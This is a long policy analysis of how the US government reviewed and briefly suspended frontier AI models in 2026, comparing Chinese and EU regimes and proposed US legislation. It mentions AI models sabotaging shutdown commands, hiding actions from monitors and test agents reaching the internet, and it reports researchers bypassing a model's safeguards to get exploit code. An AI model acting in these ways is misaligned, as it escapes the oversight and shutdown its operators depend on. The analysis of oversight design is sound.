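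On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model even to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

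The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would fall below it.

The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This disclaimer limits only what officials can claim to do under that section, and another clause preserves each department's existing legal authority. The Commerce Department kept its power over exports and used it ten days later.

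The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the threshold might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The order also provides no new money for the work.

### Eighteen days of export controls

| Date in 2026 | Event |
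|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
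| July 9 | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to the public |
| August 4 | Officials show AI companies the framework for future reviews |
| September 3 | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra after a government review |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic put strong safeguards on Fable for general use. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing to defend computer systems. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so officials had already had a chance to object.

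According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for Americans too.

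The government has not published the order or its reasons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the administration worried more broadly that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies could misuse such models. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

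Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards impossible to bypass, so if one narrow bypass justified a recall, the government would have to halt nearly every new release in the industry.

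Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted its product back. But it also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the recall.

Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had lifted the controls because Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

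According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick also wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He may have meant only that the safeguards were now good enough, not alignment in the technical sense, but a developer preparing its next model for review could not tell which he meant.

### The likely legal basis

The department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law lets officials privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. They have often done this through "is-informed" letters restricting sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security considers the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it covered every foreigner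 in the world.

Lutnick's later letter fits that explanation. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the letter states a licence is "no longer required" to export either model. The letter also mentions "deemed exports", the legal term for giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States.

A licence requirement is an approval requirement, since the exporter has to wait for officials' approval. But this one took effect after millions of people had begun to use Fable, so it worked first as a suspension, which is binding review, and then as a veto over Anthropic's return to the market. The June 26 permission for Mythos shows the veto at work, because officials decided which organisations could have the model back.

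The choice of law also determined who lost access. Export controls depend on a user's nationality, which is a poor indicator of whether that person is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable, while a hospital in Denmark could not. An order aimed at the danger might have required Anthropic to block the reported technique within a few days and left the rest of the model running.

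### OpenAI's twenty customers

The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked but did not order OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, and the company planned to start with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). McNeal (2026), citing The Information, reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Sam Altman told employees the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

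OpenAI's public announcement said only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part, and did not mention approval. Officials had a veto over each customer if OpenAI needed their agreement, but could only comment if it sent them the list for information.

Altman accepted the arrangement but told staff in a memo that it was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Hours after OpenAI announced its limited release on June 26, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

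CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 further, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had planned an open launch for June 26, changed the plan at the government's request, and launched two days after the reported green light.

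### The August framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 4 they showed it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but the White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan (2026) reported that week in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

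Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. Axios reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. During a review, the models must stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can access them and detailed logs of who does. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit versions as close as possible to those they plan to release.

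That last request lets testers examine nearly the same product that customers will get. But by then the developer has finished most of the work and probably chosen a launch date. Any objection at that stage is expensive, which pressures reviewers to keep their requests small. Reviewing a nearly finished model also doesn't prevent accidents during training, like the one at Hugging Face.

The first prominent test came within a month, when OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. OpenAI (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the review productive and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had not requested any changes, according to The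 Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

The safeguards may have been good enough that no change was needed. Or the reviewers may have had too little time or skill to find a problem, or may not have wanted to delay an American company's flagship product. Brockman's statement is consistent with all of these explanations. The June order doesn't require anyone to announce that a review has taken place or what the result was, so the public depends on what the developer chooses to say.

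The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom-of-information law and then sued. The government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that these revealed the framework only "very partly". In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, still could not tell which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether companies in the scheme could also share models with foreign governments.

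On September 29, the administration announced a second executive order and an accord with the AI industry, and Vice President JD Vance praised cooperation with AI companies as an alternative to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six frontier developers joined the accord. To carry out the accord, the president created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

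Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have long had such a body, which writes binding rules under SEC supervision. An AI version could finally produce standards that developers can read, but it could also let the six companies write the test that they and their smaller rivals have to pass.

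### Whether the government has a veto

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. It also argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other AI company, and that OpenAI understood the threat.

The timing supports this only in part. OpenAI was already working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release before Anthropic lost its models, according to Axios' source. Companies also have ordinary reasons to cooperate with a government that buys their products. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

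But the threat could matter without being the only reason. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days late, and the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Suppose a developer had known both figures and considered a day of delay and a day of shutdown equally bad. It would comply with a request if it thought refusing carried more than a 72% chance of a shutdown. But a shutdown is worse than a delay because customers have already built the model into their work. If each day of shutdown were three times as bad as a day of delay, any chance above 24% would be enough. The government can therefore get a developer to comply without convincing it that retaliation is likely.

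No developer has publicly refused a request, so nobody knows what would happen if one did. The legal power behind the requests also has gaps, since export controls would not stop a company from selling a model only to American citizens or letting its American staff use it for research. But few companies could operate under those limits. The leading developers sell worldwide and employ many foreigners, and Anthropic could not separate its American users from the rest even when it needed to.

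In practice, the US government has an unreliable veto over closed frontier models. With GPT-5.6 it resembled an approval requirement, because OpenAI waited for an answer. With Astra it looked more like a blocking power, or even a request for comments, because officials had limited time to examine the model and raised no objection. Developers cannot find out from any public document which of these they will face next time. The veto also lasts only as long as officials want to use it, so a president who lost interest in AI safety could end it without repealing anything.

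### What secrecy cost

A wrongful block is hard to detect if nobody outside the government knows why officials acted. The bypass that Amazon found may have been as trivial as Anthropic says, or the government may have had classified evidence of something worse. If Anthropic is right, Fable's users lost access for more than two weeks over something they could have done with an older model. Outsiders can't tell which account is correct, so they can't learn whether the reviewers catch real dangers more often than they raise false alarms.

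The Glasswing partners, who were using Mythos 5 to protect computer systems, also lost access to it for two weeks.

Developers also need to know what to fix. According to Anthropic, the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass is, and governments have no agreed standard for when to act on one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun to draft a scale with four criteria:

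| Criterion | A bypass scores higher if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives an attacker abilities that existing tools do not |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little effort or skill to turn into an attack |
| Discoverability | People can easily find or obtain the technique |

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion, because many weaker models could do the same work. An official using such a scale might have asked for a repair without ordering a shutdown. A clear weakness of the scale is that AI companies are writing it, and they have an interest in setting a high threshold for a shutdown. But the government could adopt the criteria and choose its own thresholds.

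Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico, PYMNTS reported. Khan blamed a lack of preparation, saying officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they later needed. The White House gave itself 60 days to design a framework, while the FDA took decades to build its staff of reviewers.

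Secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these companies attended the briefings, while open-source developers were largely left out. A start-up approaching the frontier might not know that the framework covers its model until an official contacts it. Stan also reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework.

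Sobhan reports that after the shutdown, some European lawmakers argued against depending on American AI and called for Europe to secure its own supply. They described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch". If foreign customers move to models that no American official reviews, the veto will cover a smaller share of the risk.

Publishing the NSA's tests would help developers train models to pass them, and publishing a full description of a bypass would help attackers. But officials could keep the tests classified and still publish a rule for which models they will review, as Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests. They could also publish the type of danger they found, how serious they thought it was, and what the developer had to do about it.

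Anthropic had little hope of a quick appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary law on how courts review federal agencies, and the June order states that it gives nobody a right to sue. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim, but that could easily have taken longer than the 18 days it needed to negotiate its way out. The lack of a quick appeal gave the company a strong reason to agree to conditions, including some for models it had not yet built.

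Speed is the best defence of what the government did. It acted within three days of the launch, and the developer repaired the reported weakness within three weeks. A process with hearings and published standards might have taken months, far too long if a bypass had really let anyone attack a power grid. The need for speed is a good reason to let officials suspend a model before explaining why, but it doesn't excuse them from explaining soon afterwards.

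### Political misuse

An official who can stop a model for safety reasons can also stop it for political ones. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election. A president could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Favouritism is easier when officials approve customers one at a time than when they approve a model for everyone, because each refusal affects fewer people and attracts less attention.

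This worry is bipartisan. The free-market James Madison Institute warns against "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions", such as a demand that a developer explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. It prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, but that would not remove the problem if officials can still use export controls when a company refuses.

In February the Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two were fighting over this in court when the June order came. Just Security notes that the dispute led some people to speculate that the order targeted Anthropic deliberately. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable, but OpenAI received no such order.

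The evidence for retaliation is still weak. The administration also held back GPT-5.6, although it was on better terms with OpenAI, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. A published explanation could have settled much of this argument. Without one, even a fair decision looks like possible retaliation, and a developer that has built a dangerous model can claim that the government is punishing it.

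### China's registration system

Publishing the standard does not prevent political control if the standard itself is political. Under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. This is formally a filing duty, but in practice officials examine the file and test the service, and the company waits for registration before opening the service to the public.

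A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets out what companies need to prepare. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" or encourages subversion of the state, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and inaccuracy. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer.

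This is much clearer than anything an American developer gets. The limit on needless refusals is also a good idea for any overseer, because otherwise a company can pass a safety test by making its model useless. But most of the questions concern what the model says, so the tests measure compliance with censorship better than the ability to cause a catastrophe. A model could answer every question acceptably and still be able to break into a network.

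China's system shows that requiring approval before launch need not stop an industry. The authorities had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and Chinese companies have gone on to produce some of the world's best openly available models. Approving that many services is possible partly because the tests are standardised. Searching a frontier model for unknown dangers would take much longer.

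The Chinese rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Like the American framework, they therefore place few limits on internal use.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The European Union lets developers launch general-purpose models without prior approval. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model if the developer's documents are insufficient or a panel of independent scientists raises an alert. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or source code. The Next Web rightly describes these as powers over models already on the market.

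The strongest measure is Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission, where it considers this necessary, request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. These requests are enforceable, because the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, compared with a few million dollars under the American state laws.

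The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Lutnick and Anthropic reached a similar agreement in June, but a European developer could argue from a published law and challenge a formal decision in the EU's courts.

These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how they work in practice. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models they launched before August 2025 comply with the Act.

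| Arrangement | When officials act | If they do not respond | Is there a published standard? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | Before release | The developer may go ahead | No | Closed frontier models whose developers take part |
| US export controls, as used in June | After launch | The ban continues | No | Use by foreign nationals |
| China's registration | Before public launch | The service waits | Yes, mostly about content | Services offered to the public in mainland China |
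| EU AI Act | After launch | The model stays on sale | Partly, in general terms | General-purpose models on the EU market |

If Amazon's report had gone to the European Commission instead of Washington, the Commission would probably have asked for documents, tested Fable and opened a dialogue with Anthropic. Fable would have stayed on sale during that process, which could have taken months. The delay would have done no harm if the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says, but if it had unlocked everything the model could do, attackers would have had those months to use it.

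## Proposals for a legal power to block a release

American officials took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 without a law written for that purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal legislation that month, and members of Congress have since drafted several bills. The proposals differ on whether anyone should be able to block a release, what that person would have to show, and how long the block could last.

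### OpenAI's compulsory test

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI before public release. CAISI would test each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make the decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

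Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could launch the model without penalty. The requirement would not begin until CAISI had enough expertise. A new version of a model would need another evaluation only if it crossed a set threshold.

CAISI's comments would therefore be advisory, but the developer would have to answer them publicly. That duty has some force because people the developer later harmed could cite a published warning in court. But if CAISI runs out of time, there may be no warning to publish. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed.

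OpenAI argues that CAISI should take on new duties only as it gets the people and money for them, and that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise instead of one gatekeeper. These arguments are reasonable, but they also suit a company that wants to control its own launch dates. OpenAI would also gain from the blueprint's plan to replace state frontier safety laws with a single federal one. In 2023, it openly advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

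The blueprint also argues that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab". OpenAI proposes that CAISI inform elected officials, who could then slow the whole industry. Until they did, each lab would still decide about its own models. Later that month, when the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, Sam Altman publicly announced the change as "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress.

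### Anthropic's four grounds

Anthropic (2026), in its Advanced AI Framework, wants there to be some way "to block or deter" the deployment of very dangerous models, and offers lawmakers a menu of options. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. They would also have an independent evaluator examine their models and publish its own view. A government agency would read all this and could act on any of four grounds:

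1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

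An official does not need scientific expertise to check whether a report exists. The fourth ground requires a scientific judgment, but an evaluator would make it rather than the agency. Under an option that Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. If a well-qualified evaluator with full access cleared a model that the government's scientists considered dangerous, the agency could not block its release.

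Another option would require the agency to sue, as the FTC must to stop a merger. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary restriction that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic also suggests a fast appeal and a rule requiring officials to treat equally capable models alike.

Anthropic says it wants to avoid "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". It has good reason to want this after the Fable shutdown, when an equal-treatment rule would have let it ask why OpenAI faced no similar order. The company also promotes itself as unusually careful, so rules that require careful documentation may be less of a burden for it than for its rivals.

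Anthropic's later draft bill was narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the state laws' threshold for catastrophe. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Anthropic said the draft represented the proposals in its framework, but the framework's fourth ground requires a "significant" risk, not an imminent one.

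In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that the company's business interests had won. Within days, Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

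Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. Its five original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private verifiers. Each of the largest developers would have to hire a verifier to report, at least every six months, on whether the developer's precautions were good enough. The bill defines good enough precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

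The model in the earlier example, with an expected harm of $10 billion, would fail if its expected benefits were worth $8 billion and pass if they were worth $12 billion. Nobody could calculate this so precisely in practice, but the definition requires the verifier to consider what the public would lose if the model were never released.

Failing this test would not by itself stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on that response. The July text does not expressly require the developer to make the recommended changes.

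The Secretary of Commerce would have the power to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need their agreement.

When the Secretary could act depends largely on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and its definition of a catastrophic risk closely follows the state laws. Under a literal reading, only the risk has to be present, and the deaths could be years away. A developer would argue that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless. If a court agreed, the Secretary might have to wait for signs of a plot before acting.

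The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within ten days. The Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request and show that the order rests on "adequate evidence", a phrase the bill does not define.

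A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding on the facts at that time. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. The federal district court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The order would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by renaming the model. Penalties for violations would be up to $10 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might be tempted to pay. Its executives would probably worry more about prison, since wilful violations would carry a sentence of up to ten years.

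### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models, cut off users or suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown command, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal nobody intended. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage.

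This is binding review, because the Secretary could act only after something has gone wrong. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its being issued. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

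Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Lieu cited the attack as evidence that the country needs mandatory safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). But the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached the internet, but rewriting the exception would be safer.

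Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme and handed over what officials requested, including the model's code and weights. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

Officials could not refuse a release because of the test results, though. They would give the developer a report on the risks, and it could then go ahead if it had cooperated. But the bill sets no deadline for the department's requests for material, so a determined official could keep asking for more, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. The developer could not lawfully launch until it had answered. The senators may not have intended to create this veto, and the developer would have no special procedure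 to appeal it.

### The Senate draft and the bills of December 2026

In September 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that might have gone further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The draft would also create a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking such steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

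A duty of care would put more of the burden on the developer than the FRONTIER Act does, because the developer would have to produce the proof. But the senators did not publish a text, so the deadline, appeal and penalty are unknown. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports and others in urging the Senate to let the government set binding standards and leave stronger state laws in place.

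The bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The following week, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which included a role for federal testing (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026).

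The House also moved slowly. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August one Democrat was pressing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

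*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three later, stronger proposals that were under consideration by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the proposals and has no binding federal safety standards.

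The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of these measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power would take effect almost immediately.

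Congress has passed none of these bills. Any not passed before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The table compares Anthropic's framework with the three bills from 2025 and July 2026.

| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Blocking power, through a court under one option | Temporary blocking power before launch, binding review afterwards | Binding review | Compulsory testing, then advice |
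| Trigger | Any of four listed grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | Failure to take part or supply material |
| Proof | An evaluator's or developer's finding, for the fourth ground | "Adequate evidence" at a hearing | The Secretary's determination | None about the model's danger |
| Time limit | For lawmakers to set | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None stated | None for each test; the programme ends after seven years |
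| Appeal | Fast court review | Hearing, then a court after the final order | Reconsideration, then a court | No special procedure |
| Maximum penalty | For lawmakers to set | $10 million a day; ten years in prison | $20 million a day | None stated; the minimum is $1 million a day |

### A biological risk ten days before launch

In one hypothetical case, a large developer plans to start selling a model in ten days. A qualified outside evaluator finds that the model, even with its safeguards on, could help someone with basic laboratory training make a dangerous virus, though nobody has evidence of a plot to do so. The developer disputes the finding, saying that the testers already knew the hardest steps and that published papers contain the rest.

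Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer decides whether to launch. If CAISI made the finding, it can recommend delay or better safeguards, but the developer may launch on day 10 if it publishes the finding and its own reply. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer can launch without waiting for the result.

Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator's finding gives the agency a case on the fourth ground, even if the developer disagrees. With the court option, the agency would have to sue before day 10 and ask for a temporary ban. The developer's lawyers would point out that the fourth ground covers models "as deployed" and that this model has not been deployed. Lawmakers could easily fix the wording if they noticed the problem.

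**Under the FRONTIER Act**, a verifier that considers the risk imminent must tell the Secretary of Commerce by day 3. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 5, the developer has until day 15 to request a hearing. If it waits until then, the Secretary has until day 45 to rule. The provisional order lapses on day 50 at the latest, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one. A final order issued that day would last until day 140, so the launch could slip by more than four months even if the Secretary does not renew the order.

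The developer's argument about published papers would matter at the hearing, because the bill excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form. If the verifier thinks the risk is serious but not imminent, the ordinary process is too slow to block the release. The verifier has seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary, and the developer has another seven to reply, by which time the model has been on sale for four days.

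Under the AI Kill Switch Act, nobody can stop the launch, because no incident has occurred. If a terrorist later used the model to kill ten people, the Secretary of Homeland Security might be able to act, although the company could argue that the terrorist, not the model, caused the deaths.

Under S. 2938, the developer can launch on day 10 if it has cooperated with the Energy Department. Officials can put the evaluator's concerns in their report, but they can't forbid the release.

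The Senate draft, as reported, would let the commerce secretary demand proof that the developer had taken reasonable steps, and presumably block the model if the proof was poor. How quickly the secretary could act is unknown.

In all six designs, the model goes on sale if the developer has met its procedural duties and no official objects. Of the proposals under consideration in December, only the MONITOR Act would require a regulator to approve the release.

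### Whether the government has enough experts

An official who has ten days to settle an argument about virology needs good advisers already on staff. OpenAI proposes building up CAISI first and giving it no veto. In June a House committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI's plan avoids the harm a regulator could do by blocking a good model out of ignorance, but CAISI would have no power to stop a bad one even if it became competent.

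Anthropic and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors rely on private evaluators for most of the technical work. That saves the government from hiring all the evaluators itself, but someone still has to create the profession. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write licensing rules. Developers must hire a verifier within a year of the first one with spare capacity getting its licence. The verification duty might not bind anyone for about 18 months, or at all if no applicant qualifies. The White House may speed this up. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

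Private verifiers also have mixed incentives. Under the July text, the developer chooses its own verifier, which could lead to the kind of shopping that GAO exposed with its fake medical device. But a verifier could lose its licence if a model it cleared turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it warned of the problem. It faces no comparable penalty for a false alarm. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers when the stakes are high, which would remove the developer's choice.

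The Energy Department oversees the national nuclear weapons laboratories and has experience with secret and dangerous technology, which is an argument for S. 2938's choice of agency. But the bill gives the department's experts no power to act on what they find. The SAFE AI Act would need the most government staff because officials would do the testing themselves.

### Incumbents and start-ups

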